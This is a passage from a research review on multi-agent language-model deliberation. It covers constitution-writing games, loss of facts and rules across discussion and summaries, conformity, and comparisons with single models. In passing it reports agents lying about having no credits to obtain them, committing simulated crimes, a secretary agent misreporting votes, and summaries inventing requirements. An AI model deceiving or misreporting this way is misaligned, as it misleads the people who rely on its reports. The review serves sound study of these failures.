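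The published figures suggest a different explanation. The paper lists harm, which in this game means tokens spent on punishment, as zero in every run. But in games without rules or with voted rules, the stability score is usually slightly below the sum of the productivity and survival terms, and harm is the only other term in the formula. In one game without rules, for example, the two terms add up to about 0.422, but the score is 0.416. Across the games in the table, the gaps imply that groups without rules spent 2 to 3 percent of their tokens on punishment, and voting groups less than 1 percent. Under the searched rules, the figures match to within rounding.

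The games with a multiplier of 1 provide a check on the punishment estimate, because contributions in them only move tokens between players and the group's total wealth can't fall unless somebody punishes. In these games, groups without rules ended up about 13 percent poorer than groups with searched rules. That matches the estimated punishment if each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens of wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target.

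Adding the destroyed wealth back gives an estimate of how much each group contributed.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 35% | 99% |

On this estimate, groups without rules adjusted their contributions depending on whether contributing made or lost money, while voting groups contributed about a third of their tokens either way. Voting groups still scored higher than groups without rules at 0.75 because they punished one another less. Even with nobody to enforce them, the voted rules more than doubled contributions when contributing made money, and also kept contributions up when it lost money.

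### Did no group think of punishment?

Of the 30 voting groups' final constitutions in the main comparison, 29 contain some kind of penalty, but none has a rule telling agents to pay to punish a peer. The paper's claim that these groups never proposed punishment is true only in that narrow sense, since its own examples of voted rules include a "5% penalty for contributions below threshold".

Only the public goods game, played by ten of the 30 groups, had an action for punishing other agents. Agents in the grid world could have threatened to retaliate with attacks or theft, but traders had no similar way to retaliate. The count also comes from a keyword search of adopted rules, so groups may have proposed punishments and voted them down. A safer claim is that none of the ten groups with a punish action adopted a rule to use it.

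Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members, but the prompts may matter more. Reluctance fits poorly with the fact that 29 constitutions contain penalties and that agents apparently punished without any rule to do so. The search prompt listed the punish action and its cost, while the prompts for proposing and voting on rules did not. The agents had, however, read about the action in their instructions for the game.

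*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) provides better evidence of reluctance. Its agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. They do discuss possible rules, which they then write as short computer programs and vote on, and the laws they pass stay in force in later rounds. Writing laws as code avoids the problem of a penalty that nobody can collect. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. Whether a law that removed members passed depended on when the removal would take effect and whether the ballot named who would go.

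It is also unclear how much the punishment rule helped the searched constitution succeed. Agents under it contributed nearly everything and apparently never punished anyone. The rule may have deterred free-riders without being used, but the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough by itself. A run without the punishment rule would have settled this, but the paper does not report one.

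Punishment may also work less well on AI agents than on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares AI agents with people in an earlier experiment, where the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among AI agents, the option lowered final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributors, which would discourage the contributions that a punishment rule is supposed to protect.

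### Sensible rules that waste turns

Rules can also perform badly when agents can follow every clause. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested four constitutions in an earlier version of the grid world. The researchers wrote two, one encouraging sabotage and one instructing agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third in a single attempt, and a search found the fourth.

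| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Actions spent on messages or gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Searched | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Claude's constitution included sensible-sounding instructions for agents to share information with their team and coordinate who covered which area. But each agent could take only one action per turn, so an agent that sent a message could not gather or deliver that turn. Under the "honest" constitution, one agent carrying wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. The rules found by search put depositing first and allowed a broadcast only when an agent found at least two units of a needed resource in one place.

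The benefit of silence depends on that limit. In the later grid world, Niranjani and colleagues let agents send a message and take a physical action in the same turn, so agents don't have to give up an action to talk.

Kumar and colleagues present the result as showing that one-shot design, in which a model writes the rules once, fails even when the model fully knows the objective. But the prompt they printed omits the scoring formula and describes the game as having "no explicit winner". The search received scores for the constitutions it tried, while Claude had no chance to see how its rules performed and revise them. After 11 rounds, the search's best constitution scored 0.254, below Claude's, and the search reached 0.517 only in round 18. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the search from the value of feedback.

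Searching for rules doesn't reliably work either. Three searches that each developed a single population of constitutions reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The most successful search used three populations that exchanged their best versions. The same seven grid-world rules reappear almost unchanged in the paper by Niranjani and colleagues, so the two grid-world results are not independent. One of these rules is to avoid conflict because doing so "protects score", a reason that would not apply outside the test.

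### Towns that pass their own laws

Longer simulations let agents make laws while living together, but they show less about the laws' effects. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), a detailed charter roughly halved an index of power-seeking language compared with a minimal one, but the researchers had written both.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left the lawmaking to the agents. They put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town started with the same five-article constitution, and changes needed 70 percent approval. A hidden administrator agent was responsible for carrying out whatever passed. The table combines their figures with the crime totals from Emergence AI's shorter account of the same study, also titled *Emergence World*. The figures come from one representative run per town.

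| Model running the agents | Articles added | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Mix of all four models | 15 | 3 | 352 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The town with the most new laws had no crime, but those laws may not be the reason. The agents' instructions already described violence and theft as crimes, and the GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime without adding any articles. The Gemini town added 12 articles while its crime total kept rising. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they passed.

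Approval was also a poor guide to whether rules would work. Agents in the Claude town cast 98 percent of their votes in favour, which Emergence AI interprets as a sign of rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none. These cases are not in the crime total, which counts only assault, theft and arson.

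In the mixed town, the agents approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared.

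## How are facts and rules lost between discussion and document?

A draft can lack a required rule because no agent thought of it, or because one agent raised it and the other agents or the drafting agent dropped it. Suppose the retailer's clerk agent mentions in its first message that customers have 30 days to appeal. That deadline becomes a rule only if the agents keep it in the discussion, the drafting agent treats it as important, and every summary used to write the draft includes it.

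### Counting the facts that remain

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) measures how many facts stay in a discussion. Its method, DelibTrace, starts with a news story or a moral dilemma from Reddit. GPT-5 breaks it into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone answers a yes-or-no question about the issue. The average news story has about 16 facts, 8 of them critical. GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four partial views, much as in a hidden-profile experiment, and each agent gets one view and a side to take.

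An agent's first post has to mention all of its facts. The agent then reads other agents' posts and rewrites its own, three times over, with an instruction to keep the facts and details it knows. After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts the posts still express. The group's retention is

R = |F ∩ P| / |F ∪ P|,

where F is the set of facts the agents had at the start, P is the set of facts that appear in at least one current post, and the bars mean the number of facts in a set. The check only looks for facts on the original list, so R is simply the share of them that somebody still mentions. If a story has eight critical facts and the posts mention three, R is 0.375.

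The table shows the retention of critical facts in news discussions where every agent reads every other agent's posts.

| Model | First posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.659 | 0.435 | 0.322 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.800 | 0.715 |

By the end, GPT-4.1 groups mention between two and three of the eight critical facts in a typical story, while groups running on the two newer models, Qwen and Gemini, mention five or six. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72 percent, comes from GPT-4.1 groups in which each agent reads only a few of the others. Writing style may explain part of the gap between models. When the researchers asked for brief descriptions of 100 news articles, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

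The paper also reports retention for individual agents, which is much lower, at 0.145 for GPT-4.1 after three rounds. That figure exaggerates the loss. It applies the same formula to each agent's own starting facts, so an agent's score falls when it learns from its peers, which is the point of deliberating. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more scores 4/8, or 0.5.

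### Is an unrepeated fact a lost fact?

When an agent in DelibTrace rewrites its post, its prompt contains the question, its own last post and the last posts of the agents it can read, but not the original list of facts. Once a fact drops out of every post, agents can recover it only by guessing or by remembering the story from training. An omitted fact is therefore more likely to be lost than in a human meeting, where a fact that somebody mentioned once can still affect the decision without being repeated.

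*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. A model may therefore retain something that it no longer writes, but a drafting agent has access only to the other agents' words.

The objection is stronger for systems that keep the whole transcript. A drafting agent that reads every message could include the clerk's 30 days in the policy even if nobody mentioned them again. Wan and colleagues did not test this, and their agents did not write a document.

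The scoring is also strict. GPT-5 doesn't count a fact that a post only partly expresses, so "customers have 30 days to appeal" counts as lost if the post says only that customers need time to appeal. The lost facts were more specific, on average, than those that stayed. The vaguer version may be good enough in an argument, but a clerk who applies the policy needs the number of days.

In a control run on news stories, GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own posts three times without seeing anyone else's. The share of critical facts in their posts fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in a full discussion. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents lose evidence as they respond to, summarise and align with one another. Lack of space could have the same effect, because each agent had to fit its view into one paragraph and answering others left less room for its own facts.

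### Stubborn agents, mixed models and misled readers

Telling agents to be stubborn prolonged their disagreement but barely changed how many facts they retained. Preventing early agreement is therefore not enough to keep facts in the discussion.

Mixing models seemed to help more. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 0.598 of the critical facts, compared with 0.357 for groups that combined three GPT models. Wan and colleagues credit the diversity of the agents, but most of the improvement comes from including two models that lose fewer facts. When each of the three models runs in groups of its own, average retention across the three is already between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on which agents read which others' output.

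In another test, GPT-5 compared the remaining facts with the full list and judged whether they could significantly mislead a reader. For news stories, it judged that they could in 34 percent of cases after the first round and 58 percent after the third. No human readers took part, so these figures depend on one model's judgment of what misleads people.

In another test, the researchers picked moral dilemmas with a clear answer that a single model got right when it saw the full story. After a discussion, the majority of agents got 19 percent of them wrong. This doesn't prove that missing facts caused the errors, because the groups could only match the single model or do worse, and the researchers had also told the agents which side to start on.

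### Whose views reach the drafting agent?

Facts and proposals that stay in the discussion may still carry unequal weight. Anthis and colleagues studied this in 5,947 runs of their task of dividing a budget among four priorities. The researchers randomly varied how each agent behaved and when it spoke. They then measured how close the final budget came to the one that the represented person wanted:

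similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |wanted share − final share|.

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations among Gemini models and found the same pattern. The table shows the size of the effects in the second experiment.

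| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Preferences stated as numbers | 2.45 |
| One place later in the speaking order | 0.44 |
| More analytical arguments | No detectable effect |

Allowing longer messages and making the setting less cooperative each improved the final budgets about half as much as having a representative at all. Budgets scored 75.0 points for similarity to what people wanted when those people had a representative in the group, and 68.8 when they did not, a difference of about 6 points. Going from 5 words per message to 100 added roughly 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3.1. Whether an agent argued with structured logic or personal stories made no measurable difference.

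A budget always has a line for each of the four priorities, so these experiments show that views can lose influence, but not that rules can disappear. A brief, obliging clerk agent would plausibly have more trouble getting an appeal route into the policy, but nobody has tested this.

### Where the 40 constitutions came from

Ricaud and Galushko compared each clause of the finished text with the opening proposals from the same session, looking for close matches in meaning. About half of the material had a match. Of the clauses with an identifiable source, 36 percent came from the Global Digital Rights Expert and about 15 percent from each of the other four regular debaters.

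The researchers attribute this to speaking order. Their software ran the personas alphabetically by file name, so the Expert proposed first in all 40 sessions and its articles always headed the Secretary's list. Their explanation is plausible, and *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also suggests that the first argument in a debate may pull later speakers towards it. But the Expert was also the only regular debater that could look things up in reference documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of being the Expert.

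In the budget experiments, agents spoke in random order, and speaking last was an advantage. Both results can be right because the procedures differ. The last speaker's message came just before the Policy Writer wrote a new draft, while the Expert's proposals were at the top of a list that all the debaters then reacted to.

Ricaud and Galushko also tested how much difference the debate made. For every session, they had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each write two constitutions. The first was based only on the opening proposals, and the second on the Secretary's original material, which was the summary of reactions and the final arguments.

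| Theme | Share of clauses, from proposals alone | Share of clauses, from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 20.5% | 18.4% |
| Transparency | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Existential integrity | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Non-discrimination | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Shared resources | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The changes are modest but larger than chance would produce. The researchers conclude that the debate shifted emphasis without suppressing the content of the proposals. The comparison is better evidence for the shift in emphasis than for the survival of the content. If one agent proposes a tribunal to hear termination cases and the final text has a clause on elections instead, the governance share stays the same while the tribunal disappears. Governance, the theme that includes due process, shrank by a quarter, which would fit with the missing adjudicators. But human coders had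 trouble telling governance clauses from those on transparency and existential integrity, so this two-point drop is weak evidence.

### What a summary does to a rule

A summary like the one the Secretary worked from can mention a rule and still weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that did office tasks rather than deliberating. In one example, a reviewer correctly notes that nobody may send a document to a vendor until security has approved it. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent reads the note, acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

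The researchers recorded four parts of each restriction: that the action must stop, what must happen first, who can give approval, and what to do in the meantime. These are close to the parts of an operable rule. When a model compressed the material through several simulated handoffs, 97 percent of the restrictions lost their force. The person or body with authority was missing from 89 percent of the notes, more often than any other part. A format that preserved each restriction's structure reduced the failures to 28 percent, and none of those failures led to a forbidden action.

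This may be how "the complaints manager decides appeals within 30 days" turns into "appeals should be handled fairly". But the percentages don't predict how often this happens, because Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to stress-test restrictions. Their automatic check for a named authority also agreed with a panel of model judges in only 65 percent of cases.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss in all six models it tested when agents had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. A summary can also add a rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), an agent summarising its own work turned one rejected request into a standing requirement for approval that was not in the record.

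Rules can also be lost when an agent removes duplicates. In *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated requirements for software, including a self-driving car. One agent proposed a limit of 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, so that the car could check for faults, and another proposed 30 milliseconds, so that it could plan in real time. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning scored the two requirements 0.91 out of 1, although they conflict. A language model then compared them and identified the conflict, but a drafting agent that merged similar proposals without that check would have deleted one of them.

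### Votes that could not change the text

A vote may not catch such errors, because Ricaud and Galushko found that the Secretary also misreported some votes, though they don't say how many. They could recover those votes because they had kept each debater's ballot. An organiser who saved only the Secretary's tally would have had no way to notice the errors.

With Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every clause. Its opening proposals already looked like everyone else's, so the models had never properly taken on the role, rather than losing it during debate. With GLM-4.5-Air, the Hegemon opposed 94 percent of clauses.

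Constitutions had the same mix of themes whether or not a determined Hegemon took part. Its one vote out of six couldn't defeat a clause, and the analysis used the draft from before the vote, so any influence had to come earlier. Some of its proposals did get into the text. It supplied 7 percent of the traceable clauses although it took part in only half of the sessions, which is about the same rate as most other debaters.

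A lone participant can have far more effect by introducing a false fact. Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation and the opposite side of the argument, and gave the other agents true facts from the same news story. The misinformation appeared in 59 percent of the final outputs.

### Why agents agree so early

One explanation is that agents copy one another. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions and examined those on which they disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer, the agents changed 37 percent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29 percent to a peer's answer when shown the others' choices without the reasons. These switches corrected 349 errors, introduced 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 316 cases.

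Agents answered correctly 14 percent of the time when one of their four peers gave the correct answer, 61 percent when two did, and 89 percent when three did. A clerk agent may have similar trouble persuading the others if it alone sees the need for an appeal route, although they can add a clause to a policy without giving up an answer of their own.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this agreeableness largely to training on human feedback, which rewards answers people like and so discourages confrontation. Their experiments did not vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis.

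The other explanation is that agents drift towards a view that the model already had. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, expressed this as an equation. For an agent that reads one neighbour, it is

new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x),

where x is the agent's confidence in an answer, y is the neighbour's confidence, and b is the agent's hidden prior view. The numbers α and β set how strongly the neighbour and the prior view pull on the agent. Suppose x is 0.5, y is 0.6, b is 0.9, α is 0.2 and β is 0.35. The neighbour adds 0.02 and the prior view adds 0.14, so the agent's confidence rises to 0.66, which is higher than either agent's was before. Agents that only averaged their opinions could never get there.

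Pokharel and Dantu tested the equation on groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from symptoms. With Llama-3.1-70B, confidence in the correct diagnosis rose well above every agent's starting point in 77 percent of runs, and the equation predicted new runs much better than averaging did. With the two other models, it had no clear advantage. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the prior view from the agents' answers.

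Wan and colleagues also found evidence of drift, but it has another possible explanation. The majority view after a discussion matched the model's own direct answer in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and setting. However, the model had read the full story before answering, so a group that pooled its facts well would also tend to reach the same conclusion. The sealed monologues of Jang and colleagues are better evidence of a shared leaning, because the agents moved towards a majority without hearing one another.

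The two explanations can work together. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that individual bias and conformity jointly push a group into a biased consensus, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely. Such drift could remove a rule or restore one. If a model's idea of a normal refund policy includes an appeal route, drift towards that idea would put a missing appeal route back. Unusual provisions that only the retailer needs would be most at risk of being lost.

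### Nobody has followed one rule all the way

All this evidence covers separate stages, in different experiments with different tasks. No published study appears to trace a single required rule from where an agent first raised it to its absence from the final text.

Systems that track proposals have mostly followed the accepted ones. *ArgRE* (2026) records how each accepted software requirement developed, step by step, from its first proposal, but tracing back from accepted requirements can't reveal the rejected or forgotten ones. Cheng and colleagues follow requirements forward through their procedure and report that 94.9 percent of the meaning is preserved. That figure comes from comparing whole sets of requirements, so a set can lose one item and still score highly.

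Anthis and colleagues come closest with their policies on AI swarms. They counted cases where a simulated person's most-wanted rule was missing from the group's policy, but did not check whether that person's agent had ever proposed it. Their count therefore mixes rules that the group dropped with rules that nobody raised.

Ricaud and Galushko have published their transcripts, so someone could trace where this detail was lost. They could search the opening proposals behind the 24 constitutions whose termination clauses don't specify who may end an agent, looking for a court, a tribunal or any other decision-maker. If the proposals contain none, the agents never thought of one. If some do, the summaries and final arguments should show where it was dropped.

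## Does deliberation beat one model writing alone?

A model that writes a policy alone can't lose a rule in a handoff or a vote, but it has no other agent to point out what it overlooked. Because a group uses far more computing, researchers need to give the single model the same budget to test fairly whether discussion makes up for the rules a group loses. For example, a retailer that pays for a five-agent discussion could instead spend the same money on several separate drafts from one model and keep the best one.

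### Picking the best of five answers

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested this alternative on 270 questions with reference answers. Five small models each wrote an answer. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five and picked one. The researchers compared this with three "deliberation protocols":

- In blind ranking, GPT-4o-mini ranked the five answers without knowing which model wrote them.
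- In rubric scoring, an agent scored each answer on several criteria.
- In the "senate debate", each answer had a defender. The defenders made opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o chose the winner.

Only the debate involves an exchange of reasons. GPT-4o then judged which method had produced the better answer.

| Method | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best single answer | 82.5% | 6,400 |
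| Senate debate | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Blind ranking | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Rubric scoring | 0.6% | 8,346 |

The gap is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o picked the baseline's answer and later judged it, and a model tends to make the same choice when it compares answers a second time. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 68 percent of the time. The paper describes head-to-head comparisons with the baseline, but the four win rates add up to about 100 percent, so they look more like shares of a single four-way contest.

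All three protocols return one of the original answers instead of merging them. Kaushal and Singh suggest that deliberation loses information because agents have to combine several answers and may average out their strengths, but that can't explain these results. It may well happen when agents draft a document together. Blind ranking differs from the baseline mainly in using a weaker model to choose the answer. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they answered questions rather than drafting documents.

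### A debate with labels and a form

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) tested a much more structured procedure, Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). One of its four agents defines the problem, one explores options, one challenges them and one combines ideas. Each contribution must have one of 14 labels, such as "propose", "challenge" or "bridge".

The agents begin with private proposals, which the procedure groups into at most five options. They then challenge, revise and score the options. If no option wins after two rounds, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules picks one, as happened in 51 percent of sessions. Each session ends with a "decision packet" that contains the chosen option, unresolved objections, a minority report, next steps and conditions for reopening the decision.

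Prakash ran DCI and four alternatives on 45 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. A newer Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them. In the table, "voting" means four agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer, while "self-consistency" means one model tries several times and keeps the best result.

| Method | All 45 tasks | Policy analysis (10) | Hidden profile (5) | Routine (5) | Tokens per task |
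|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 8.82 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 8.26 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 8.55 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 8.03 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

DCI beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks. More than half of that lead came from ten software-architecture tasks, on which unstructured debate averaged only 5.78. On the other 30 tasks, the lead was about 0.5 points.

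The single agent scored 0.60 points higher than DCI overall, and DCI used about 62 times as many tokens. Routine tasks explain only part of the gap, since the single agent was still about 0.36 points ahead without them. It also scored higher on policy analysis, the category closest to writing rules.

DCI beat the single agent only on the hidden-profile tasks, which require combining partial information from different perspectives. It led by 0.31 points on five tasks where every method scored above 9. In the published procedure, every agent receives the same problem statement, so the facts may have been scattered through the task description. That is easier to handle than facts that different agents hold privately.

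It isn't clear which parts of DCI help. Prakash removed the specialised roles, the labels and the closing procedure in turn, on 25 tasks each. The average score was slightly higher every time, though the differences could have been due to chance.

All DCI sessions produced a complete decision packet, compared with 1 percent of the single agent's answers. This shows that the software filled in the form, since the final step in the published pseudocode always returns a packet with the same headings, whatever the agents have said. A packet for the retailer's refund policy could have an entry under every heading and still lack an appeal route, because "unresolved objections" can include only objections that an agent raised.

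The form didn't lead DCI to identify more problems, either. The single agent named an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections per task, while DCI named 4.3 and 3.8. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but these numbers don't suggest that complete packets were more thorough. Prakash found that the agents invented tensions on routine tasks, so even a minority report may not reflect a real disagreement. The packet still lets a reviewer find the objections without reading a long transcript.

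### Spending the same amount on one model

Many studies compare a group with one answer from one model, which favours the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see how much this matters. Five of them also reported a stronger baseline, which combines several answers from one model without discussion, for example by majority vote. Groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the stronger baseline. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent the whole field.

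*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent procedures with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Five of the six were less accurate overall than the single agent. One of them, ChatEval, used 4.3 times as many tokens. In a sample of 371 maths problems, ChatEval changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones.

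But ChatEval also scored 85 percent on IFEval, compared with 63 percent for the single agent. IFEval tests whether a text follows explicit instructions, such as those about length or format, so it is closer than a maths test to writing a policy from a list of required rules. The study doesn't show whether a single agent could have made the same gain by using the extra tokens to check its own work.

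Results also conflict when methods are compared using the same amount of compute. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that groups make better use of the same compute, especially with mixture-of-agents, where a model reads several answers and writes a combined one. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, mixture-of-agents scored about 7 points below majority voting when both used the same number of tokens. That experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

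Groups have done better in experiments with newer models, but on a different kind of task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents twelve hours for tasks such as writing faster code for graphics chips or formalising mathematical proofs. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, and members of a team shared notes in a forum. With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten ten-agent teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where both were tested. At equal dollar cost, the small teams beat five runs of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of eight tasks.

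Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple approximation:

expected best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N),

where μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is how much attempts vary and N is the number of attempts. Working in teams raises μ. Running several teams also gives the researchers more than one attempt to choose from, which a single big team does not.

Choosing the best attempt requires a reliable scorer, and these tasks had automatic ones. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), which found that teams beat a single Claude Code agent on graphics-chip tasks at controlled budgets, also used automatic scoring. The search that produced better constitutions than voting did also scored each version. The retailer could have ten teams write ten refund policies, but it would still need a way to tell which was best.

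### What 746 people preferred

A group might also be worth paying for because people trust its decisions more. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 746 people in the United States, who divided AI safety budgets among four priorities. Each person tried three processes, in random order and on different topics:

- In direct discussion, the person joined four AI agents in a discussion. No other people took part.
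- In representation, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated both kinds of discussion as fairer than the single AI. The difference in fairness ratings between direct discussion and representation was not statistically significant.

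Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the fairness gap. The 68 percent comes from a questionnaire given after each process. When participants compared all three processes directly, representation closed about 58 percent of the gap.

The ratings measure which process people liked, not which one produced the best budget. Like the simulated people's ratings of the swarm policies, they can't reveal that a rule is missing if nobody thought of it. Because the priorities were fixed in advance, the experiment also can't show whether discussion would help a group notice that a refund policy needs an appeal route.

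### Mixed models, budgets and open disagreement

Some designers try to improve deliberation by making agents less alike. In Flechtner's pilot, more varied personas increased disagreement but did not measurably improve coherence. Using different models is a more substantial change. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that giving each value perspective its own model significantly reduced artificial consensus in policy discussions. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and less consensus doesn't necessarily mean a better policy.

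Prakash found that mixing models may improve a council's quality. On architecture tasks, a council of two Gemini and two GPT-4o agents scored 8.71, compared with 8.13 for four Gemini agents. But the trial had only five tasks, and the mixed council did no better than a single Gemini agent, which scored 8.73.

Another option is to force agents to make trade-offs, as in the budget tasks that Anthis and colleagues used to provoke disagreement. The retailer could have its agents divide staff hours among fraud checks, record-keeping and appeals. Their choices would show how much each agent values appeals, but only because someone had already included appeals among the choices.

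A third approach is to report unresolved disagreement as a result instead of asking agents to agree. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It picks a set of stakeholders for a policy question and gives each one an agent. An agent that objects must quote the argument it is attacking, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system then reports how each position would turn out according to several value systems, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

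Similar systems treat disagreement as information for whoever makes the decision. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) compares agents' reasons as well as their verdicts on whether to keep or remove online content, which can reveal when agents agree for different reasons. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes over data centres, gives two personas the same evidence and measures whether their positions become the same.

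This could help the retailer's managers see that the fraud investigator and the complaints clerk want different refund limits. Somebody would still have to choose a limit and write the rule. The result also depends on who takes part, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". Their paper describes the system but doesn't test whether its reports lead to better policies than a single model's.

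### When several agents are worth their cost

If one model can have all the relevant information, dividing that information among several agents is usually a mistake. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a hidden-profile task with four options. After debating, they chose correctly 18 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The five agents together mentioned all of their private facts in only 6 percent of cases. One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

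Stronger models have a milder version of the same problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients. In some runs, one agent handled all the patients. In others, each patient had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows how often GPT-5.6-sol agents both booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who lost a slot.

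| How the facts arrived | One agent for everyone | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| All in one call | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| Spread over several calls | 92.6% | 56.9% |

In 57 percent of the Claude Opus 5 teams' failures on patients whose facts were spread out, the agent handling the case had all the facts, so sharing them was not the only difficulty. Explicit instructions, such as to book a same-day visit before ending the call, raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent without those instructions reached 84.3 percent. A clear procedure made more difference to these teams than the ability to talk, since Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message one another did better than those whose agents could.

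If it can, the retailer should therefore give one model both the lawyer's advice on records and the clerk's experience of appeals. Separate agents make more sense when privacy or conflicting interests prevent the parties from sharing everything with one model. Even then, the procedure should require each agent to disclose the facts it is allowed to share.

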